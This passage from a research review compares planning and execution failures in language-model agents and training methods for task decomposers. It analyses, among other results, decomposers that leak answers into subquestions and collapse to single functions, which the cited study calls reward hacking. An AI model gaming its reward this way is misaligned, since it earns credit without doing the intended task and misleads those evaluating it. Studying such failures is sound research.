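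Hu and colleagues also tested five of the models without the background passages. The split stayed the same, so the difference in results measures how much the passages helped.

| Model | Subproblems, with background | Whole problems, with background | Whole problems, without | Value of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 90.6% | 65.6% | 25.0 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.2% | 87.5% | 51.6% | 35.9 points |
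| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 57.8% | 20.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 90.2% | 78.1% | 46.4% | 31.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 83.7% | 68.8% | 40.6% | 28.2 points |

All of these points come from the background provided with the human plan, though in an ordinary comparison they would count as a benefit of the plan itself. With the same list of subproblems, GPT-5.5's execution gap is 9 points with the background and 34 without it.

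The background supplies steps as well as facts. For one subproblem, about tiny particles held in place by light, it derives the equations for their motion. Without it, three models each made a different mistake in the derivation and ended up with different equations. The scientists had already split the main problem into parts, but the models still had to find the steps within this one. In another case, all three models replaced the unusual formula in the problem with the textbook version, an error that has little to do with planning.

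The decomposition gap can't be measured on SciCode yet, because neither study had models divide the main problems themselves. A run that did so would be easy to add. Models now score up to 92% on whole problems when given background, and the run would show whether they still need scientists to divide the problems for them.

### From informal proofs to formal ones

The closest equivalent for mathematics is *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), which tested proofs in Isabelle, a language whose proofs a computer can check. First, a person or a model drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A second model then turns the draft into a formal outline, which states the intermediate claims exactly but leaves out their proofs. Finally, an automatic prover tries to supply each missing proof.

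For example, the draft proof that n² + n is always even might say that n² + n equals n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive integers must be even. The outline states those two facts as separate claims, and the prover has to establish each one and then the conclusion.

The experiment allowed 100 attempts at each of the 244 competition problems in the miniF2F test set. The prover and its built-in shortcuts solved 20.9% without a draft. Drafts by people raised this to 39.3%, and drafts by the largest version of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematics, raised it to 38.9%.

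| Author of the draft | Problems solved | Gap to human drafts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39.3% | |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 38.9% | 0.4 points |
| Minerva, 62 billion parameters | 37.7% | 1.6 points |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters | 35.3% | 4.0 points |

The gap shrinks as the model grows, to a single problem for the largest version. Over 60% of the problems remained unsolved even with a human proof to work from. On the face of it, this is some of the best evidence against the first view.

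Even with a human draft, a model chose the intermediate claims for the formal outline, and it could get them wrong or leave gaps too large for the prover. The execution gap of 60.7 points therefore also reflects part of the decomposition. The comparison may also favour Minerva, because it can draft a new proof for every attempt, while each problem has only one human draft.

Later systems write the formal subgoals themselves and keep splitting them. *Hilbert* (2025) pairs a general-purpose model with a specialised prover for Lean. The prover tries the theorem first. If it fails, the general model writes an informal proof and a formal outline, and the system treats each gap in the outline as a new theorem, which it can split again. Hilbert solved 99.2% of miniF2F, about 6.6 percentage points more than the best public system before it, and 70% of PutnamBench, a much harder set of university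 competition problems.

Hilbert's success rate rose when the system could split subgoals more times, but some of that gain may come from the extra computation rather than better subgoals. The results show that a model can find enough useful subgoals to solve most competition problems without a person's help. They don't measure the decomposition gap for the problems it failed to solve. Measuring that gap would require supplying the lemmas without their proofs, as it would for the conjectures that Astra failed to solve.

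## Whether agents fail because of their plans or in carrying them out

A contest problem or a theorem contains everything the solver needs, so a model can in principle work out a complete plan before it starts. An agent usually can't, because it has seen only part of the website, computer or simulated house it acts on, and the right plan may depend on the parts it hasn't seen.

In one task, Aghzal and colleagues asked their web agents to find the deals for the Great Escape, an amusement park, on the Six Flags website. The human plan has two steps: go to the park's page, then to its ticket store. GPT-5-nano, which had seen only the homepage, planned to select the park, look for a deals section, and search the ticket and price pages if there wasn't one. That is sensible for someone who doesn't know where the deals are listed. The human plan is shorter because it comes from people who had already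 found the way through the site, so it includes information about the website as well as splitting the task.

An agent can rescue a bad plan by observing its environment and revising the plan, or ruin a good one by clicking the wrong button. Both possibilities make it harder to tell whether the plan or its execution caused a failure.

### Human plans on live websites

The 104 tasks in the web study come from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark in which experts marked the points an agent must pass through to complete each task. GPT-5-nano turned these marks into steps, which the researchers corrected by hand. The agent then worked from this human plan, from its own plan in ordinary language, or from its own plan in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). PDDL is a formal notation in which each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. For example, searching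 for a product has the effect that search results are visible.

With the human plans, GPT-5-nano completed every step on 38.5% of the tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. Their execution gaps, the shortfalls from 100% success, are about 64, 71 and 83 points.

The human plans averaged only three steps and about seven actions, so small errors had few chances to accumulate. If every step is equally likely to succeed, a 38.5% success rate over three steps means that each step succeeds about 73% of the time, which is poor for steps like going to a park's page.

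Many of GPT-5-nano's mistakes were basic. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. In one case it had to filter a list by the safety department, but instead clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. Some of the execution gap also depends on the software around the model. When the model had to write out each click or entry in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a list of the actions available on the page.

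GPT-5-nano's plans in ordinary language led to worse results than the human plans, but its PDDL plans did nearly as well. The decomposition gap therefore depended on how the researchers asked for the plan, and with PDDL it was small. The PDDL plans were also shorter, with 4.4 steps on average against 5.5, and only 15.4% of their steps had no counterpart in the human plan, against 29.4%. (The plan isn't quite the only difference, because the model that checks each step also sees the PDDL conditions.)

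Some of the steps without a counterpart were precautions. For a task about a video game guide, the ordinary-language plan included another search in case the first one found nothing suitable. An agent that hasn't seen the site might need that step, even though an expert who has seen it doesn't.

Once the agent had seen more of a site, its revised plans worked better but resembled the human ones less. In the revised PDDL plans, the share of human steps with no counterpart rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may come from the instructions, which told the model to leave out steps it had already completed if it kept the old plan. But the instructions can't explain all of it, because the ordinary-language plans show no such rise. The gain in success may not come entirely from better plans, since a revised plan also gives the agent a second try, and the study doesn't compare this with a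 second try at the old plan.

GPT-5-nano judged the results for all three models. The researchers checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 41 of 50 on single steps and 43 of 50 on whole tasks. Errors at that rate can't account for an execution gap of 64 points, but they could easily hide or create a small difference between human and PDDL plans. All three models are also small and cheap, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best agents.

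### Agents that don't follow their own plans

The comparison above assumes that the agent uses its plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three fairly small open models on household tasks from ALFWorld, software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and web tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena.

Many agents run in a loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a little reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In the first condition, the model worked in this loop without a plan. In the second, it chose a way of planning and wrote a plan, which went into the prompt for the same loop, but nothing forced the agent to follow the plan. In the third, the model chose one of four ways of planning, and an ordinary program passed the task to an executor built for that choice.

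Agents often departed from the plan when it was only in the prompt. A run counted as following the plan if all the steps that could be checked took place in order, with any number of other actions in between. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, 22% to 45% of runs followed the plan in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 12% did in the ninth. On WebArena, 42% to 68% did. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps but 21% of those with six or seven.

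These percentages are rough. A program judged whether agents followed their plans, and the researchers compared its judgments with two people's on 100 ALFWorld runs. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.31 and 0.34 with the two people, who often disagreed themselves and scored only 0.35 with each other.

Success rose sharply when an executor enforced the plan. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on 134 ALFWorld tasks. For the last four rows, the researchers used the same executor on every task, regardless of what the model would have chosen.

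| Condition | How the agent works | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Takes one action at a time | 44.0% |
| Plan in the prompt | Takes one action at a time, with its plan as extra text | 48.0% |
| Predefined | Follows a complete plan without changing it | 55.6% |
| Sequential | Updates the rest of the plan as results come in | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and passes them to workers | 84.0% |
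| Search | Carries out several plans separately, then a judge picks the best run | 91.8% |

Making the agent stick to its plan cannot account for most of the rise from 48% to 92%. The predefined executor does only that, and it gained less than 8 points. The sequential executor completed every step of its plans and still failed on more than a third of the tasks. The hierarchical executor completed its whole plan on only 37% of the tasks, yet it solved 84%. Most of the gain seems to come from other features of the executors, such as separate workers for separate subgoals and several attempts at the same task.

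Part of search's advantage comes from its extra attempts. The researchers let the ordinary loop try each task three times without a plan, and the same judge picked the best run. Search was still ahead by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. But an agent can only carry out several plans if it can start again, which is possible in a household simulator but not after it has sent an email or bought a ticket.

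The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek solved 38.4% of the tasks without a plan, 36.0% with a plan in the prompt and 44.2% with the hierarchical executor, which gave its best result. Planning did not help on Mind2Web, where DeepSeek completed 5.8% of the tasks without a plan and 5.7% with the best executor.

Plan quality doesn't explain the differences between executors. A judging model scored DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. The plans in the prompt and the plans for the sequential executor both averaged 2.84, but their success rates were 48% and 64%, respectively. The plans for search averaged lower, at 2.53, but had the highest success rate. Even among tasks with the same executor, a plan's score was almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded.

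### Choosing how to plan

The 92% figure depends on the researchers using search for every task. When DeepSeek chose the executor itself, it solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks, which is 24 points more than with the plan in the prompt but 20 points less than with search for every task.

Oota and colleagues could measure that loss because they had run all four executors on every task, a method they call forced dispatch. They knew which executors solved each task, so they could calculate the success rate of any set of choices without running the agents again. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model's own choices did worse than using the single best executor for every task.

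They then shuffled each model's choices among the tasks. A model that chose search for a third of the tasks still used it for a third, but no longer for the ones it had picked. If the models were matching executors to tasks, shuffling should have lowered their scores. It made no reliable difference on any benchmark.

Most of the loss in matching tasks to executors comes from a general preference for weaker executors, and much less from failing to see what a particular task needs. Perfect matching, which uses the best executor for each task, would have solved 84% of the ALFWorld tasks with Gemma-4-26B, against 60% for the best single executor, but it also gives each task four chances instead of one. With three retries, the best single executor did about as well as perfect matching on three of the benchmarks. The preference for weaker executors should be easier to fix, and examples of tasks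 paired with executors did help in most cases. In one ALFWorld setting, they raised DeepSeek's success from 66% to 81%.

Choosing an executor is a much coarser decision than splitting a task. The model picks one of four general procedures and still has to write the plan, and no condition gave it a correct one, so this doesn't measure the decomposition gap.

### A complete plan compared with one action at a time

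Web tasks require agents to read pages and find buttons as well as plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) removes those extra demands by using 50 tasks written in ordinary language. Each task has a hidden PDDL version that determines exactly which actions the rules allow and whether the agent has reached the goal. The tasks include stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving patients between hospital beds, where a plan has to account for beds being dirty after patients are discharged.

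In the offline version, the model reads the task and writes a complete plan. In the online version, it acts step by step and can check the current state at any point, but one action that breaks the rules ends the run. GPT-4o had the best result in both versions, solving 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks offline, with chain-of-thought prompting, and 40% online. Every model did worse online, even when the comparison was limited to the basic method in each version.

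The online version is never harder in principle. An agent can read the full task description, write the same plan it would have written offline, and carry it out with actions to spare. The simulator performs each permitted action exactly as described. So if an agent does worse online, the cause is how the agent works rather than the environment.

Illegal actions ended 84% of the failed online runs on solvable tasks. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. The lack of checking can't be the full explanation, because the offline planners couldn't check anything and did better. The researchers think the agents commit to actions before they have a complete plan. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because none of the three agent designs had to write a whole plan before acting.

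These failures are hard to classify as either planning or execution errors. Offline, 89% of the failed plans also contained an illegal action. A model that puts a patient in an unsuitable bed makes the same mistake in both versions, but it looks like a planning error in a written plan and an execution error in a run.

The study also compared six ways of prompting for a plan offline. With plan-and-solve, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 57.5% to 75.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45% to 65%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's fell from 25.0% to 22.5%. No prompt produced a statistically significant gain after correction for the risk of chance findings across 20 comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks, a gain had to reach at least 25 points to be significant. Plan-and-solve may well have helped the two stronger models, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

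Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes several beginnings of a plan and scores them itself, used about 22 times as much text as a direct request and did worse for three of the four models. Search also compares several plans, but it was the best executor for DeepSeek on ALFWorld. The important difference is probably that search judges plans by the results of carrying them out, while Tree of Thoughts has the model score plans it hasn't tried.

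The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. A judging model scored the plans of 12 models without carrying them out, and all 12 did better at choosing the next one to three actions than at planning a whole task. GPT-4o got 57.6% of the short choices right and 19.5% of the whole plans. But the model starts each short choice from a record of what has happened so far, and an error doesn't affect later steps, whereas an agent in the formal test has to get every action right. If its errors were independent, a model that makes 77% of its choices correctly, as GPT-5 did, would get ten in a row right only about 8% of the time.

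The contrast also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 got 74.5% of the whole plans right, only 3 points below its score on the short choices, while the gap for GPT-4o was 38 points. But irrelevant tools hurt GPT-5's whole plans much more than its short choices. When the researchers added between two and ten of them to the list, its score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans and from 85.3% to 78.7% on short choices.

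### Tasks that nobody can do

A good planner should also notice when no plan exists. Ten of the 50 tasks in the formal test were impossible. In one, the robot couldn't pick up a ball because neither of its grippers was free. The models could declare a task impossible, but they did so in only 32 of 360 runs on these tasks, or 8.9%. They made that claim about a solvable task only once in 1,440 runs, so they weren't making it at random.

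The models look much better in the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where GPT-4o refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory requirements. In the formal test, it recognised between none and four of the ten impossible tasks, depending on the method. Since both tests used GPT-4o, the difference probably comes from the kind of impossibility. A reader can often spot a contradiction in the instructions without planning anything, but it takes some planning to see that removing a city's only truck makes a delivery impossible. GPT-4o also did worse in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* when the obstacle was less obvious, refusing 39% of the tasks with missing information and 30% of those with a missing tool.

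### Replacing the plan and labelling the failure

The disagreement between these studies is partly about what counts as evidence. One approach is to change the plan, keep everything else the same and see whether more runs succeed. Another is to read the failed runs and label what went wrong.

Sun and colleagues tried the first approach as well, on 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, and 200 from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use. The model wrote a plan and carried it out. In a separate condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticised the same plan, the model revised it once, and the same executor carried out the new version. These are the results on τ²-bench, where the reward runs from 0 to 1:

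| Model | Reward without a plan | Reward, first → revised plan | Plans judged correct, first → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

Better plans helped modestly, which is good evidence that the original plans were holding the agents back. The share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 points, but the reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. On ToolSandbox, the agents' runs scored 3.4 to 5.5 points higher out of 100. Either the agents still failed with correct plans, or the judge accepted incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro also had reference information that the agents couldn't see. It was instructed not to reveal this, but its criticism may have contained hints that a model revising its own plan wouldn't normally get.

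*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes the labelling approach. The researchers lengthened tasks in four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and robot simulations) by adding steps or joining tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success fell abruptly beyond a certain length, which differed between areas. A judging model then sorted the failures into seven categories, and the researchers concluded that planning errors and memory problems dominate on long tasks.

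The two studies use "planning" differently, so this result may not contradict the web study, in which execution was the main obstacle. In one example that *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* classes as a planning error, an agent has to find the answer with the most votes on a web page. It doesn't switch the sorting from "New" to "Top", and then cites a comment with few votes. In the web study, "find the answer with the most votes" would be a step in the plan, and failing to change the sorting would count as an execution error.

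The study's headline split, 72.5% process-level failures and 27.5% design-level, can mislead in the same way. The process-level group includes planning errors, but also misread instructions, trouble with the environment and early mistakes that spread to later steps. So 72.5% is not the share of failures due to planning or the share due to execution.

The labels are fairly consistent. On 40 failed runs, two people's labels agreed at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judging model agreed with one person at 0.84. The judge can therefore apply the categories much as that person does, but the labelled mistake may not have caused the failure, and the agent might have failed even without it. The researchers also argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Counting failures can't establish that, because a stronger model might make fewer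 mistakes of every kind.

Park and Kwon (2026) argue in *Multi²* that splitting a task into subgoals reduces planning failures, but that small errors in execution still build up over a long run because the executor hasn't been trained to correct them. In their opening comparison, on a set of text-based science tasks called ScienceWorld, an earlier system that sets subgoals did better than plain ReAct but still got worse as the tasks grew longer. Their own system, with a separately trained planner and executor, held up better. This fits their argument, but the systems differ in more than the executor, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better execution.

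The table lists what each study changed in its main comparisons and how it decided whether an agent or a plan had failed.

| Study | What changed | How failure was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Aghzal and colleagues | The plan, with the same executor | By a judging model |
| Sun and colleagues, agent test | The plan, with the same executor | By the benchmarks' scores |
| Sun and colleagues, main benchmark | The model and the type of planning task, with no plan carried out | By a judging model |
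| Oota and colleagues | The executor, and the form of the plan with it | By the benchmarks' own tests |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | The prompt or agent design, and whether the model acted or only planned | By a formal checker |
| Wang and colleagues | The length of the task | By labels added after the run |
| Park and Kwon | The whole system | By task performance |

Only two of the six studies replaced the plan and kept the executor. Aghzal and colleagues supplied plans from people who knew the websites, and most runs still failed. Sun and colleagues improved the agents' own plans and found small but consistent gains. These results are compatible, because the plans had real faults but correcting them left many failures in place. The evidence from replaced plans therefore points more towards execution than planning as the source of failure, at least for the small and older models in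 those tests. None of the six studies tested the leading models of 2026.

Replacing the plan also has a weakness, because a plan can cause problems that look like bad execution. On the Six Flags task, GPT-5-nano's PDDL plan was to open the deals section, select the Great Escape and read the deals. The agent opened the deals for a different park, then tried three times to choose the Great Escape from a menu that didn't respond. Choosing from a menu is part of execution, but the human plan went through the park's own page and might have avoided that menu. To find out which was at fault, researchers could restart the agent where it got stuck, once with the human plan and once with the old plan and a stronger executor.

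## Whether models can be trained to decompose better

If models write weak decompositions because they have had little practice, training should narrow the decomposition gap. A model can be trained to imitate human decompositions, but those are expensive to collect, and a plan can resemble a human one without working. Recent studies train on results instead. A planner called the *decomposer* splits a problem into subproblems, a solver uses them to try the problem, and the decomposer earns a reward if the answer is right. Reinforcement learning makes the decomposer more likely to write whatever earned a reward. This method requires correct final answers for the training problems, but not correct plans.

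The reward has an obvious weakness, which is that the solver is most likely to succeed if the decomposer tells it the answer.

### Learning from the solver's success

In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer and a solver on mathematics. They call the solver the reasoner, and both models started from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

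In the first stage, the decomposer wrote subquestions for each training problem, and a copy of the original model tried the problem several times with the subquestions in its prompt. The reward was 1 if at least one attempt was correct and the subquestions were in the required format, and 0 otherwise.

In the second stage, the trained decomposer wrote subquestions for the whole training set. The reasoner mostly practised on the problems alone, by ordinary reinforcement learning. When it did badly on a problem, it tried again with the subquestions. The researchers then trained it to produce the correct solutions from these attempts when given only the problem. In the final tests, the reasoner had no subquestions. The researchers repeated the second stage with three other models, using the same decomposer. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

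| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With help from subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 23.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is 3.1 points for the first model and about 1 point for the others. Doubling the number of attempts per problem in ordinary training left the first model at 23.2%, so extra attempts don't explain its gain. However, more than half of the gain comes from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and 2025, which have only 30 problems each. On OlymMATH-Hard, where the untrained model scored 2.1%, the new method did worse than ordinary training (1.8% against 2.9%).

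Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the average score on four of the benchmarks. The full method scored 35.4%, and training without subquestions scored 30.4%. When the subquestions stayed in the prompt while the reasoner learned the solutions, most of the gain disappeared (31.0%). Without the step that withholds subquestions on problems the reasoner can already solve, the score was 32.1%. When they also stopped varying the prompts, it fell to 28.9%, lower than training without subquestions.

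Training the first model to copy a stronger model's solutions also worked badly, lowering its average on the eight benchmarks from 20.9% to 18.3%. When the text it had to copy included the subquestions as well, its average fell to 17.7%.

### When the answer ends up in the subquestion

In one problem from the paper, 28 students in a class of 50 enter a mathematics contest, 21 belong to a science club and 6 do neither, and the question is how many do both. Chen and colleagues trained one decomposer with no format requirement and a reward for success on a single attempt. In its "subquestion" for this problem, the decomposer subtracts 6 from 50 to get 44, compares that with the sum of 28 and 21, and gives 5 as the number who do both.

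The solver can copy that answer. The training itself produces this leakage, which turns the decomposer into a second solver. This is also a poor way to help, because a small model's written-out solution is often wrong. The table shows how often the original Qwen model, given subquestions from different decomposers, solved a problem at least once in several attempts, averaged over the same four benchmarks.

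| Decomposer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.2% |
| Rewarded for a single attempt, no format check | 35.3% |
| Rewarded for any success in several attempts, no format check | 36.5% |
| Rewarded for any success in several attempts, with format check | 38.2% |

The two rewards differ in how much a leak pays. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, rewarding a single attempt pays *p* on average. Rewarding at least one success in *n* independent attempts pays

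average reward = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a vague hint gives the solver a 30% chance and a written-out solution gives it 90%. The single-attempt reward is then 0.3 for the hint and 0.9 for the solution. With eight attempts, the other reward is 0.94 for the hint and almost exactly 1 for the solution, so there is little to gain from writing out the solution. (These numbers are invented.)

The choice of reward probably affects leakage more than the format check does. The leaky example passes the check, which requires only a marker that opens the subquestions and some text after it.

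Chen and colleagues searched the full method's subquestions for phrases such as "Answer is" and found none. This is weak evidence that the subquestions don't give away the solution, because the leaky example doesn't contain that phrase either. Their length is better evidence, since the full method writes about two subquestions per problem, 50 to 60 tokens in total, which is usually too short for a complete solution.

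These subquestions have the opposite fault. They are hints about the topic more than a decomposition. For the class of 50, they ask how to apply set theory to the information and how to set up equations relating the sets. Neither is a smaller problem that someone could solve, and the second would suit any problem about overlapping groups. Perez and colleagues got nearly half of their benefit from randomly chosen subquestions, so it would be worth testing the reasoner with subquestions written for some other problem.

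### A small decomposer for a large solver

In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023) had already trained a decomposer separately from its solver. The decomposer was a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, and the solver was OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-003. The solver tried the problem first. The decomposer used that attempt to write subproblems, which the solver answered one by one before returning to the original problem.

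On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the solver scored 41.6% with chain of thought and 45.4% when it wrote the subproblems itself. With subproblems from the much smaller trained model, it scored 53.2%, or 54.5% if the decomposer could see the first attempt. The solver never changed, so the gain over its own subproblems must come from what the decomposer wrote. (The advantage wasn't universal. On geometry, the solver's own subproblems did slightly better, at 22.0% against 21.4%.)

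The decomposer learned from much more than the solver's success, though. It first learned to copy subquestions that text-davinci-003 had written after being shown a worked solution, and some of these gave away part of the solution. In one problem, 3 of the 15 boots on a field belong to Jake, and the task is to find the chance that none of 4 boots taken at random are his. One subquestion asks for the probability of choosing "one of the 12 boots not owned by Jake", which gives away the result of subtracting 3 from 15. In the later reinforcement learning, a correct final answer was only one of five parts of the reward, and two others compared the solver's steps with a correct worked solution.

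Juneja and colleagues also compared training the decomposer with training the solver, using LLaMA 13B in both roles. On AQuA, the untrained solver scored 17.7%. Training it raised the score to 19.4%, while adding a trained decomposer to the untrained solver raised it to 22.0%. This suggests that training the decomposer helps more than training the solver, at least for a model that weak.

### Programs built from separately written functions

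In programming, it is easier to stop a decomposer from handing over the whole solution. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to list and describe the functions a program needs, while a second copy writes the code. If the decomposer writes code anyway, as it did for the main function in one of the paper's examples, the system keeps only the function headings and descriptions. A description can still reveal the method, but it can't supply a finished program.

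The second copy writes each function several times without seeing the code of the others, so any version of one function can go with any version of another. With *n* functions and *k* versions of each,

pieces to write = n × k

possible programs = k^n

Six functions with eight versions each are 48 pieces of code, which combine into 262,144 programs. Running them takes little compute compared with having a model write that many.

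Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers reward decompositions that make a solution findable, even if most attempts fail. If a fraction *p* of the programs for a problem pass the tests, the score for that problem is

score = β × ln(p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Training rewards a decomposition by how much the score drops when its programs are left out. The researchers set β to 0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B. At that value, the score is already 0.68 when one program in a hundred passes, and rises only to 0.95 when half pass.

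The next table gives that model's results on 279 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The third method is whole-program training that gives a reward when at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

| Tokens per problem | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rewarded for one success in eight | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
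| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

Decomposing helps only when the model can write a great deal. At the largest budget, DecompRL leads the next best method by 2 points, or about six problems. Some of that lead may come from testing more programs, because the comparison counts only the text the models write. DecompRL runs up to 4,096 programs for each decomposition, and a problem counts as solved if any of them passes the hidden tests.

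Training was still necessary. With about 4,000 tokens, the untrained model solved 14.0% of the problems by writing whole programs and 11.0% by writing separate functions. Training raised the success rate with separate functions to 18.0%. On the easy problems, the trained system did worse than the original model, which can often solve them without breaking them down.

During DecompRL training, the decomposer lists fewer and fewer functions. If it lists only one, it has passed the whole problem to the other model unsplit. Decugis and colleagues treat this as a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They tried adding a bonus to the reward based on the number of functions, but that led to reward hacking too.

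### Practice problems for a model that never succeeds

A model trained only by rewarding success learns nothing from problems it never solves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, studied this case with Llama 3.2 3B. They collected mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, then made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student.

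The teacher writes sets of 64 practice questions with answers. The student trains briefly on one set and then tries a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy:

reward = accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice

Normally the student then goes back to its earlier state, and the teacher tries again. But if the rewards stay high enough, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

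The teacher isn't given the hard problems, so it can't put their answers into its questions. It can't decompose those problems either, so its questions are closer to the easier exercises a textbook puts before a difficult one.

The researchers tested students on hard problems kept out of training, allowing 32 attempts at each. A student trained only on hard problems from the MATH benchmark solved 9.6% of the test problems. Adding the teacher's practice questions raised this by 9.3 points, while allowing four times as many attempts during ordinary training raised it by 2.8. Even with the practice questions, the student solved only about 2% on a single attempt.

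Sundaram and colleagues also trained a student on the 6,750 human-written problems in MATH's official training set. Training on the teacher's questions for MATH, a few hundred at most, produced three quarters as much improvement. This is a rare direct comparison between help from a model and help from people, though it doesn't measure a decomposition gap.

Training made the teacher better at writing useful questions but no better at solving the hard problems. Another model checked the questions that had helped students most and judged only 32.8% of the teacher's solutions to them fully correct. Untrained teachers sometimes wrote equally useful sets of questions, so training mainly helped the teacher write good sets more reliably.

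The choice of reward also mattered. Some teachers were rewarded for writing moderately difficult questions, whether or not these helped with the hard problems. Their questions were more often correct (55%) but covered a much narrower range, and one of the three teachers trained this way was almost useless.

Easier problems can also help when a model writes them for a specific target problem. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) and *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) both call these "stepping stones". *Simplify, Agree, Distill* prompts the model for problems strictly easier than the target and forbids it to restate the target or solve anything. *Asking the Right Questions* manually reviews the most helpful stepping stones for 100 competition problems. Most were smaller or more constrained versions of the target, and very few helped by practising a technique. A smaller version can show the solver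 a pattern even though its answer isn't part of the original solution, so a training method that accepts only true subproblems might exclude some of the most useful stepping stones.

### Whether a trained solver still needs the decomposition

Wei and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better decompositions would keep helping as training data grows. In their tests, a model that answered directly overtook one that followed human decompositions after 100 to 250 training examples in one case and 250 to 500 in another.

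That comparison is uneven because only the direct model had been trained on the task. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues trained both kinds of model on all the available data, and no way of adding the human decompositions significantly improved on direct answers. Answering the subquestions one at a time did much worse. The researchers blame the training method, which gave a learning signal only to the last step.

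These were small models answering familiar kinds of question, and their training included the correct answer to every example. A model that fails a problem 128 times has nothing comparable to learn from, because ordinary reinforcement learning requires occasional successes. This may be why subquestions still helped Chen and colleagues' reasoner. With subquestions, it solved some problems correctly for the first time, and it did better when it then learned to work without them.

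### Better decompositions or better solvers

Training seems able to improve both the decomposer and the solver, but most of these studies can't show how much each contributed to a system's gain. To find out, researchers have to vary each one while keeping the other fixed.

Chen and colleagues' experiments do part of this. With the solver fixed, training the decomposer raised success from 34.2% to 38.2%, so its subquestions became more useful. The reasoner also improved even when it was given no subquestions, so it became a better solver. But the ablations don't include a reasoner trained with subquestions from an untrained decomposer, and those subquestions might have helped it nearly as much.

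None of the studies measured whether training narrowed the decomposition gap. Measuring this would require comparing the model's plans with a correct plan before and after training. The contest problems that Hadhoud and colleagues used would suit this well because they come with expert editorials. The solver would have to stay fixed too, because the gap can also shrink when a better solver no longer needs a plan.

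Decugis and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that decomposition itself improved. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a decomposer and a code writer in separate runs, each with an untrained version of the other. They then paired decomposers and code writers from different stages of those runs. The best pair combined a decomposer trained for 21,000 steps with a code writer trained for only 3,000. In a related test, skipping the code writer's training altogether did not hurt performance. The researchers conclude that the decomposer was the main bottleneck.

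Even with better decompositions, this model solved fewer problems by decomposing them than by writing whole programs at a moderate budget. It solved 14.5% of 117 contest problems with DecompRL, compared with 26.6% when it used the same number of tokens to write whole programs.

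## How much of a staged success belongs to the model

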